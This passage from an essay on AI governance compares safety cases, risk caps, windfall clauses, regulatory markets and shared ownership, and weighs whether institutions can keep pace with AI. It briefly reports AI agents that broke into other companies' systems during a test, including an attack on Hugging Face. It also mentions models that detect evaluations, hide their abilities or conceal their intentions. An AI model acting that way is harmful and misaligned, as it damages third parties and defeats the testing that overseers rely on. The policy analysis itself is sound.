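A developer that pays for the risks it creates may still hurry to beat a rival. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the worked example in Gan's model, published the proposal *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries.

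The plan relies on safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that uses evidence to argue that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. Companies in aviation and nuclear power already write them. Under the plan, assessors would estimate the risk and the government would cap it.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that take precautions fall behind. Under a cap, a company couldn't go ahead without good precautions, so it would have to get better at safety to win.

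The cap would need to cover the whole industry. Suppose the government accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe each year. If it allowed each of ten companies to create that much risk, the total could be about 1 in 1,000, so it would have to divide the limit among them. This would stop a company from adding to the danger merely because its rivals had already created some, which OpenAI's clause about its rivals might allow.

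Nobody can yet measure such a small chance of losing control of an AI. The developer's own report may also be biased. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries that writing a safety case would harm researchers' judgment, because they would be trying to argue that a model is safe. Independent assessors could challenge the safety case, but only if they had enough expertise and access.

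Few such assessors exist. OpenAI has published a proposal for a national safety law, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds it far more specific about overriding state laws than about assessors, thresholds and methods of measurement. If Congress overrode state laws first, the industry would get what it wanted before the new system could work. Anthropic has proposed testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's. But that agency left much of the work of approving the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, so even an established regulator can depend too much on the company it oversees.

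Semafor reports that critics who want AI to advance quickly object to Plan A. A delay could reduce danger and also postpone cures for diseases. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers". In the group's scenario, the economy still grows extraordinarily fast, and only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The scenario describes what the group hopes a slowdown would allow, and it could easily be wrong.

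Another objection is that China would overtake the United States. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that Chinese developers depend so much on American progress that slowing it would slow them too. This argument weakens as China catches up, because its developers have less left to copy.

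### Sharing the prize

Rivals also have less reason to race if the loser shares in the winner's success. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race between two completely hostile teams, the risk of disaster was 50%. If the winner had to give the loser a quarter of the prize, losing would be worth a third as much as winning, so enmity would fall from 1 to 2/3 and the risk to 25%. If the winner had to give up a third, both teams would choose total safety.

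OpenAI made a related promise in its 2018 charter. If a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. But OpenAI would decide whether a project qualified, and its employees and investors might lose a lot if it kept the promise.

Companies could also merge. In Gan's model, two racing labs are less dangerous than three. But the merged company would have more power over everyone else, and the merger might break competition law.

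*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, proposes that companies promise in advance to give away part of any extreme profits. The threshold could be 1% of the world's annual output, or more than $1 trillion today. A company that thinks it is unlikely to earn that much would expect signing to cost it little.

The money would go to the public, however, not to the losing companies. In the two-team race, this makes the prize smaller without making losing better, so the teams take the same risks as before. A windfall clause helps somewhat in Gan's model, where labs have more to lose than the prize. If the winner had to give away half the prize, each of three labs would accept a month's delay for a hazard reduction of about 5.8% rather than about 8.3%, but that is still 23 times the reduction needed under a common rule. The clause is therefore a better way to share AI's wealth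 than to prevent racing.

The promise might not last, either. OpenAI made a similar promise when it capped investors' profits, and it removed the cap in 2025. A company that owed the public hundreds of billions of dollars would have an enormous incentive to escape the agreement and could afford the lawyers to attempt it.

### Making rules faster

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark propose that private companies do much of the regulating. The government would decide what results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to hire a licensed regulator. These regulators would compete to find better methods and could pay experts more than a government agency can. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* describes a similar proposal for government-authorised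 independent organisations to check AI systems.

Developers might hire the most lenient private regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark would have the government oversee the private regulators and withdraw the licences of those that failed. That could work well for frequent harms such as fraud, but a regulator that was careless about rare catastrophes could keep its licence for years before one happened.

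Legislators can also pass a rule early and have it take effect only when tests show that AI has reached a certain level of ability. Slow lawmaking does less harm if it starts years before the rule is needed. But this approach depends on reliable tests, which Anthropic has struggled to design, and models may detect that they are being tested.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended preparing such thresholds in August 2026. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to help develop tools to slow the automation of AI research if necessary. The institute found good evidence that companies were automating their research, but less evidence about how much this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. It therefore made 23 recommendations that it thought would be worthwhile even if the danger proved small. *23 low-regret recommendations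 for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, gives a shorter version.

If automated research crossed a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move chips and staff from the riskiest research to safety work or to new products and services. This partly answers the objection that slowing down sacrifices AI's benefits, because customers could make more use of existing models in the meantime. The institute thinks AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

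Several of the recommendations would help the government learn what companies are doing. Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside AI companies. Companies would also have to report accidents involving models they use only internally. According to the institute, neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose that one of its internal models had hacked into other companies' systems.

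These measures would mostly make it possible to slow down later. The institute doesn't ask companies to slow down now, and the centre's guidelines wouldn't bind anyone, so companies would have as much reason to hurry as before. Some of the recommendations may also conflict. The institute wants the United States to extend its lead over China through tighter chip controls, and also to develop guidelines with China for managing the risks. A lead would give the United States more time and bargaining power. But if China were far behind, it might not join a pause, as in Roussel and colleagues' model.

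The testing centre's history suggests another weakness. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, notes that its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, lasted less than two years before the government repurposed it. Wallsten also warns that premature rules can push investment and talent in the wrong direction, and that both are then hard to redirect. But he cites work by Steven Callander showing that waiting gives an industry time to gain the political power to shape its own rules.

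Wallsten proposes an independent institute of about 14 scholars to study the incentives of companies and governments, at a cost of about $12 million a year. He bases the idea on the RAND Corporation, which helped develop the theory of nuclear deterrence. The institute would be cheap, but RAND and its collaborators took about 15 years to develop that theory, and AI companies may not wait that long.

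### Changing who owns the companies

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes letting people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies that build AGI. The host government would still regulate safety, but it would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose punitive taxes on them. Even rival countries could invest, perhaps up to 20% each.

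A team that owns part of its rival loses less if the rival wins. If each side in the two-team race owned 20% of the other, losing would be worth a quarter as much as winning, and the risk of disaster would fall from 50% to 33%. But dividends won't satisfy a country that fears military domination. It might also doubt that it would receive them, since Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. Bostrom suggests placing some data centres abroad, where other countries could seize them if the United States broke its promises.

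Google is already a rough example of a company with a financial stake in a rival. It owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, yet the two still compete to build the best models, though they might have competed even harder without the investment.

Bostrom compares his model with a nationalised American project using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If all Americans shared the benefits of a national project equally and nobody else received anything, the coefficient would be about 0.96. By this measure, his model is slightly more equal, even though rich people own most shares.

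Control could be shared much less equally than ownership. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, ordinary shares carry one vote each and founders' shares carry 1,000. Founders who owned 1% of the company would have 91% of the votes if everyone else held ordinary shares. His model could also involve a single company that buys its competitors while the government waives competition law. This would remove the domestic race but concentrate power further. With several companies, the race would continue, and their new shareholders might demand faster growth.

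A government could instead build AGI itself, which would end the contest between its own companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines a project under the direct control of the US government and identifies seven safety features to reduce its risks. But the government would then both build AGI and oversee its safety, the same conflict of interest that the Atomic Energy Commission had. Secrecy would make oversight harder. Bostrom notes that Harry Truman didn't learn about the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, until he became president.

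An international project could give more countries a say and reduce competition between them. Bostrom doubts that governments would agree on one in time, or that it could keep up with private companies. His own model, open investment in AI companies, is easier to start because anyone can already buy shares in some of them. But those companies still compete with each other, so open investment alone does little to slow them.

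| Mechanism | Incentive changed | Requirement | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Developers pay for harm | Victims who can sue and prove the cause | Harm too large to pay for |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Warnings become expensive | Smaller accidents that reveal the danger | Courts must estimate a catastrophe's probability |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurers gain from safer behaviour | A mutual or forced pool | Cover far below the worst losses |
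| Safety cases with a risk cap | Safety becomes necessary to compete | Skilled, independent assessors | Nobody can measure the risk well |
| Merger or promise to help a rival | Losing costs less | Trust and legal permission | Concentrated power |
| Windfall clause | Winning pays less | A promise that survives success | Little effect on racing |
| Regulatory markets | Regulators profit from better methods | A government that can judge results | Developers choose lenient regulators |
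| Rules triggered by capability | Crossing a threshold brings new duties | Reliable tests | Models may hide their abilities |
| Institute for Progress's measures | Little now, but limits become easier to impose | Funding and expert staff | Most are preparatory |
| Open Global Investment | Rivals share the gains | Trust in property rights | Investors may want speed |
| Government project | Domestic competition ends | Strong outside oversight | Builder and overseer are the same |

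## Are institutions unfit by structure, or only slow?

Every proposal for changing AI developers' incentives needs an institution to carry it out, such as a court, a regulator or a treaty organisation. Some critics think existing institutions can't do this, however hard they try. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some technologies will let people cause harm too great for anyone to repair or pay for.
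2. Some of those people will have reasons to risk it, even if almost everyone else objects.
3. Courts, regulators and treaties won't stop them in time.
4. The delay comes from how these institutions work, so more money, effort or talent wouldn't help.

If all four statements are true, only a new kind of institution could govern such technologies. If only the fourth is false, existing institutions are merely slow, and a bigger budget or a clearer law might be enough.

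### When one person can do too much

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, for useful inventions, or grey, for mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He thinks we were lucky, because nobody knew this when Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933.

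Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make civilisation's devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

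A made-up example shows why ordinary policing might fail. Suppose one person in 10 million, or about 800 people worldwide, would use a weapon that could destroy a city. If police stopped 99% of them, the other eight might each destroy a city. That would be horrific, but civilisation would probably survive. If the weapon were a virus that could kill billions, stopping 99.9% of them would still leave a 55% chance that at least one person succeeded.

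Other technologies, such as a weapon that guaranteed victory to whoever struck first, might give ordinary leaders a reason to cause destruction. Better policing wouldn't help, because governments would be the danger. Bostrom thinks that surviving every such technology would take constant surveillance of everyone and much stronger global governance. But a government that could watch everyone might be impossible to remove.

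It may be enough to keep dangerous viruses difficult to make. One proposal is to have a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone, so that laboratories wouldn't need their own machines. If only 100,000 people could then make such a virus, the chance that any of them wanted to use it would be about 1%. The real chance might be higher, because some experts are dangerous. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

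Bostrom says it is an open question whether his hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He describes a technology that present institutions couldn't handle. Nobody yet knows the facts about nature that determine whether AI or biology will produce one.

### Competition without limit

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) describes a trap that can form without malice or a single deadly invention. In one example, 1,000 fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. But each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them makes any money. A filter that costs $300 a month would remove a farm's waste, and if every owner runs one, they all earn $700. If one owner then switches his off, he earns $999 while the others earn $699. The others soon switch theirs off too, and every farm is back to earning nothing.

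Alexander thinks that in much of life, whoever sacrifices some other value for a competitive advantage prospers, and the rest must do the same or disappear. He names this process after Moloch, a god to whom ancient people supposedly sacrificed children. Spare resources, physical limits and cooperation have held it back. He expects technology to weaken all three, although it could also make cooperation easier.

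In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi replies that this despair comes from assuming perfect competition, in which anyone who gives up the slightest advantage loses at once. Real competitors can usually give up some advantage and survive. Anthropic says it held back a finished model for months in 2026, and it is still one of the leading developers.

Another reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, suggests that people are 95% selfish rather than 100%, but that isn't enough to save the lake. If an owner values a dollar lost by someone else at five cents, he counts the harm from his own waste as about $51 a month, so he still won't pay $300 for a filter. Even completely selfish owners would each gain up to $700 a month from a rule that everyone obeyed, so they would willingly pay for an inspector. The trap depends on owners being unable to punish anyone who cheats.

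The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected evidence that people can often manage shared resources themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 let each villager send only as many cows to the shared pasture as he could feed through the winter. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers drew lots for fishing spots and then rotated, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. In the arrangements that lasted, members knew who belonged to the group, and they could help change its rules. They also watched one another, and punished first offences lightly and repeated ones more severely.

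Ostrom studied failures as well. At Bodrum, also in Turkey, the number of boats grew quickly and the owners split into rival groups that couldn't agree on rules. In a 2003 article in *Science*, she and two colleagues wrote that communities govern shared resources most easily when they can monitor use cheaply, keep outsiders away and talk to each other often, and when technology changes at a moderate pace.

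Frontier AI meets only some of these conditions. The few leading developers know each other well, but they can't easily see what their rivals are training, and the technology changes quickly. Ostrom's villagers themselves suffered if they ruined their pasture, but AI developers could agree on rules that suited them and left everyone else in danger.

### Accidents that good managers can't prevent

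In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents even if good people run them. Their parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw, and one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. A plant with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs of components that might affect each other, so engineers can't test every pair.

Three Mile Island was Charles Perrow's main example in *Normal Accidents*. Adding safety devices doesn't always help, because each device is another part that can fail. In 1966, a piece of metal added for safety at the Fermi 1 reactor came loose and blocked the coolant, causing a partial meltdown. The Atomic Energy Commission had approved the reactor against its experts' advice.

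Perrow also thought that no organisation could manage such a system well. The people on the spot need freedom to improvise because the system is complex, but they also need to follow central orders immediately because failures spread fast. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, since better management couldn't resolve this conflict.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, all of which had very few serious accidents. A carrier's crew normally obeys a strict hierarchy, but during flight operations even a junior sailor can stop a landing that looks unsafe. Crews also reward people for admitting mistakes. When one sailor reported losing a tool on the deck, aircraft had to land elsewhere while the crew searched for it, but his commanders commended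 him for speaking up.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by examining the safety record of American nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder on a fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. The alarm set off the wrong bell at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots of nuclear-armed aircraft prepared to take off, believing that war had begun. Sagan found so many such incidents that he ended up closer to Perrow's view, although none had caused a nuclear explosion.

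Both theories can be largely right. Good management can make accidents very rare, as the Berkeley researchers found, but it can't rule them out. Rare accidents are tolerable for an airline, which can survive a crash, but not for a system whose first serious accident might kill everyone.

AI developers would also find it hard to copy a carrier's crew. Sailors become reliable by practising the same landing thousands of times, whereas an AI company replaces its models every few months. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations that already had good records, so their work shows that high reliability is possible, but not how many organisations could achieve it.

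### When governments no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control of their institutions without an accident or an AI rebellion. Governments and companies serve people partly because citizens vote and customers can go elsewhere, and partly because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes and follow orders. If AI did most of this work, institutions would have less reason to look after people. The owners of the most successful AI could also use their wealth to change laws and public opinion, which would make the loss of control harder to reverse.

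More than four fifths of US federal revenue comes from individual income and payroll taxes, so the government has a financial reason to keep people healthy and employed. Soldiers can also refuse orders, which military robots might not do. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed.

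Countries that rely on oil revenue offer a partial test, because their governments depend less on taxing people's work. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. Norway was a democracy before it discovered oil and has remained one. So a government that needs its people less may still serve them if they already have firm control over it. But even Norway needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army, and AI could reduce a government's dependence on its people much further than oil has.

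A more hopeful view is that AI could make governments better at their jobs. In 2025, San Francisco's city attorney used an AI tool from Stanford University to search the city's laws for outdated reporting requirements, a task that would have taken people far longer. Regulators could use similar tools to read every accident report or check a company's safety case. But governments can also adopt AI too quickly. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law.

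Technology could also help with inspections that rivals reject because they would reveal secrets. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) mentions a form of encryption that lets a DNA company check an order without seeing its contents, and methods that could let nuclear inspectors verify something without learning more than necessary. He thinks surveillance will be necessary but wants its design to prevent abuse, so that nobody has to trust the people in charge, though he says nobody yet knows how to do this.

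These tools could help a slow government catch up with AI companies. They do much less to solve the problem that Kulveit and his colleagues describe, because a government with excellent AI inspectors, tax collectors and police might need its citizens even less. Citizens would have to secure their control over the government before they lost the bargaining power that comes from being needed.

### Does AI leave enough time to adapt?

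The law professor Simon Chesterman made the structural argument about AI in Just Security while the EU's AI Act was still a draft. He argued that those with the most power to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, and vice versa, which he calls the tragedy of AI governance. Companies want to sell their models, powerful states fear driving innovation abroad, and global bodies struggle with any problem that requires everyone to cooperate.

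He also describes how quickly expertise has moved to companies. In 2021, the US government spent $1.5 billion on academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent the same amount on DeepMind alone. About 70% of people who finish a PhD in AI now go into industry, compared with 20% two decades earlier. International organisations make this worse because they give companies little role, so the people who control the technology may not take part in discussions about it.

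Since Chesterman wrote, the EU, California and New York have all passed laws on advanced AI, so these barriers aren't absolute. But Congress, which has the most leverage, still hasn't. Chesterman himself proposed an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, so he presumably thought something could work.

Nielsen expects markets to supply too little safety against many of AI's dangers, because the harm will appear years later, as with asbestos, or fall on other people, as with air pollution. Safeguards inside a model also don't last if anyone can download and retrain it. He cites a group including Kevin Esvelt, which spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to give far more help with making pandemic agents.

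Nielsen's favourite example of success is fire safety. As of 2014, Americans were spending more than $300 billion a year on better materials, alarms, inspections and other protection, rather than trying to invent a match that can't burn a house down. Institutions can therefore provide safety that markets don't, but they need time to put these protections in place. Nielsen has considerable faith that, without superintelligence, people would solve such problems as they arose. But he fears that superintelligence would discover new dangers 10 or 100 times faster than people have, while institutions would build defences no faster than they do now. On this view, slow institutions could be fatal even if nothing is wrong with their structure.

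Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions will have more time to adapt. They argue that AI's effects depend mostly on how people use it, which changes slowly even when models improve fast. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station, until owners redesigned them around production lines. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

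They also point out that companies have often competed at the expense of safety, and that regulation has repeatedly stopped them. One of their examples is American steamboats, whose boilers had been exploding since the 1810s. Congress passed a weak law in 1838, but only a stricter inspection law in 1852 made much difference. The fix took about four decades, but it didn't require a new kind of state. In a more recent example, the self-driving car company Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence in California and shut down, while the more careful Waymo pulled ahead.

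Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media is a harder case for them. People can usually tell when a car has caused a crash, but researchers still argue about whether a feed has harmed its users, so neither customers nor regulators punished companies quickly. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others social media.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. In August, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* that the share of American firms using AI had risen gradually, from 18% to 22% in eight months. Adoption has been much faster inside the companies that build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. If the most dangerous use of AI is to build better AI, slow adoption elsewhere gives little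 protection.

The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test, is a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They expected a system that behaved badly to fail such tests before anyone trusted it with important work. The agents did fail, but they damaged another company in the process. Narayanan and Kapoor also set aside military AI, where fear of a rival is strongest.

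Another of their predictions looks less likely to be right than it did in 2025. They doubted that AI would be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't clearly against a donor's interests, though, so the prediction could still be right.

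### Comparing five technologies

If structure alone determined how well institutions handle technology, the same kinds of government should have done about equally well with different technologies. The table compares five technologies.

| | Nuclear power | Nuclear weapons | Biotechnology | Ozone-depleting chemicals | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of actors** | Utilities and some states | Nine states | Thousands of laboratories and companies | A few large producers at first | A few frontier developers, many users of copied models |
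| **Physical chokepoint** | Fuel and large reactors | Plutonium or enriched uranium | DNA suppliers, but only partly | Chemical factories | Advanced chips, until someone copies the model |
| **Visible warnings** | Accidents that instruments detect | Hiroshima, then fallout from tests | Few, because outbreaks are hard to trace | The ozone hole | Break-ins by agents, but many faults stay hidden |
| **Cost of restraint** | More deaths from coal | Fear of defeat | Small for mirror life, large for medicines | Small once substitutes existed | Lost profits, medicines and perhaps military power |
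| **Who pays for harm** | Owners up to a limit, then the public | People everywhere | Mostly the public | People everywhere | Companies if victims can trace the harm, otherwise the public |
| **Speed of change** | Decades | Fast until the 1960s, then slower | Fast in some fields | Slow | Length of tasks doubles about every four months |

With no world government, countries have almost stopped making ozone-depleting chemicals, but they also built far more nuclear warheads than they needed to deter an attack.

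Restraint seems to depend more on what the actors must give up than on how many of them there are. Almost 200 countries joined the ozone treaty, while two superpowers took decades to make deep cuts in their arsenals. Giving up a refrigerant didn't leave any country vulnerable to an enemy. Biologists gave up mirror life easily because it offered them so little.

The table has more features than technologies, so other explanations also fit. People may remember these five cases because they went unusually well or badly. The comparison is good evidence that present institutions don't always fail, but it doesn't reliably show which feature decides the outcome.

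AI is hard to control because holding back could mean sacrificing almost as much as giving up nuclear weapons would, finished models are easy to copy, and the technology is changing faster than any of the other four. The main thing that makes control easier is that frontier developers need huge numbers of advanced chips, which only a few factories can make. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this dependence will last, because developers keep learning to train good models more cheaply.

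The history of nuclear power also suggests that structurally unfit institutions can be fixed. The United States and Japan each gave one body the job of both promoting reactors and overseeing their safety. Better staff wouldn't have removed the conflict between those roles, so the bodies were structurally unfit. Both countries replaced them with separate regulators through ordinary legislation, but took decades to do so. A society that can redesign its institutions may still fail if it takes this long.

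Most AI regulators haven't had a fair test yet. The European Commission's AI safety unit is so small that if it fails, we won't know whether a larger one would have succeeded. More funding wouldn't solve every problem, though. The Commission can keep an American or Chinese model off the European market, but it can't stop the developer from building and using it at home.

### The histories nobody lived to write

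All this evidence comes from a world that survived. If a technology had killed everyone in 1962, nobody would be here to compare institutions. Bostrom thinks luck, rather than wise policy, has kept humanity from inventing a "black ball" (a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it), and it is hard to refute him by pointing to our survival.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the risk of such use had been 1% a year, the world would still have had a 44% chance of getting through those 81 years without it. At 3.6% a year, the chance would have been 5%. The record is therefore evidence against a very high annual risk, but it is compatible with a risk of 1%. If a 1% risk continued for another thousand years, the chance of avoiding nuclear war throughout would be about 1 in 23,000.

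Survival may tell us even less about disasters that would leave no survivors. Anyone looking back will find that humanity survived, whether the risk was 1% or 90%. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect an "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

Philosophers disagree about how much it matters that we could not have observed our own extinction. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed his own death, yet he would be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, our survival is some evidence that the danger was small. The problem also matters less for nuclear war, since many people would probably have survived to write about it.

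Near misses give better evidence because people survive to study them. In 1954, the designers of the American bomb test Castle Bravo expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would react. Some years earlier, physicists had calculated, correctly, that a thermonuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Nielsen is glad that the mistake was in the lithium calculation rather than the atmospheric one.

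Nielsen also credits two Soviet officers, Vasili Arkhipov in 1962 and Stanislav Petrov in 1983, with each preventing a full-scale nuclear exchange. Scholars dispute how close these incidents came to war. In each case, one man's judgment may have been all that prevented it, or other officers might have stopped the attack if he hadn't. A long list of near misses can be evidence that disaster was close or that the safeguards worked.

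Institutions can also look worse than they are because historians rarely write about inventions whose early problems people largely solved. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, accepts that there are thousands of these for every failure like leaded petrol.

### Learning from accidents people survive

Most safety reforms came after an accident that was frightening enough to change people's minds but small enough that they could still act. American utilities set up their own inspectors after Three Mile Island, Congress tightened drug regulation after thalidomide, and OpenAI paused some training after the attack on Hugging Face. Biologists acted on recombinant DNA and mirror life before any disaster, but they gave up relatively little by stopping.

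Learning this way is much more dangerous if the risk grows quickly. Suppose a technology has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year. If the annual risk stays the same, a country that takes ten years to reform its institutions faces a total risk of about 1%. If the risk doubles every year, the total is about 3% after five years and 72% after ten. A delay that hardly mattered for steamboats or early reactors could then be disastrous, even though the institutions were no worse.

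AI may also give poor warning, because a model that hid its intentions until it was powerful enough to act on them might cause no smaller accidents first. Narayanan and Kapoor see deception as an engineering problem, and expect AI to help researchers detect it. Nielsen expects people to fix many of AI's early problems, but he also worries that this success will make waiting for trouble look wise until a problem arrives that nobody can fix afterwards.

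Chesterman thought the biggest flaw in his comparison of AI with nuclear energy was that AI had given no warning comparable to Hiroshima, whose effects people still felt when diplomats negotiated the nuclear agency's founding. The break-ins of 2026 were much milder. They led companies to pause and admit outside evaluators, but Congress has not yet passed a law in response.
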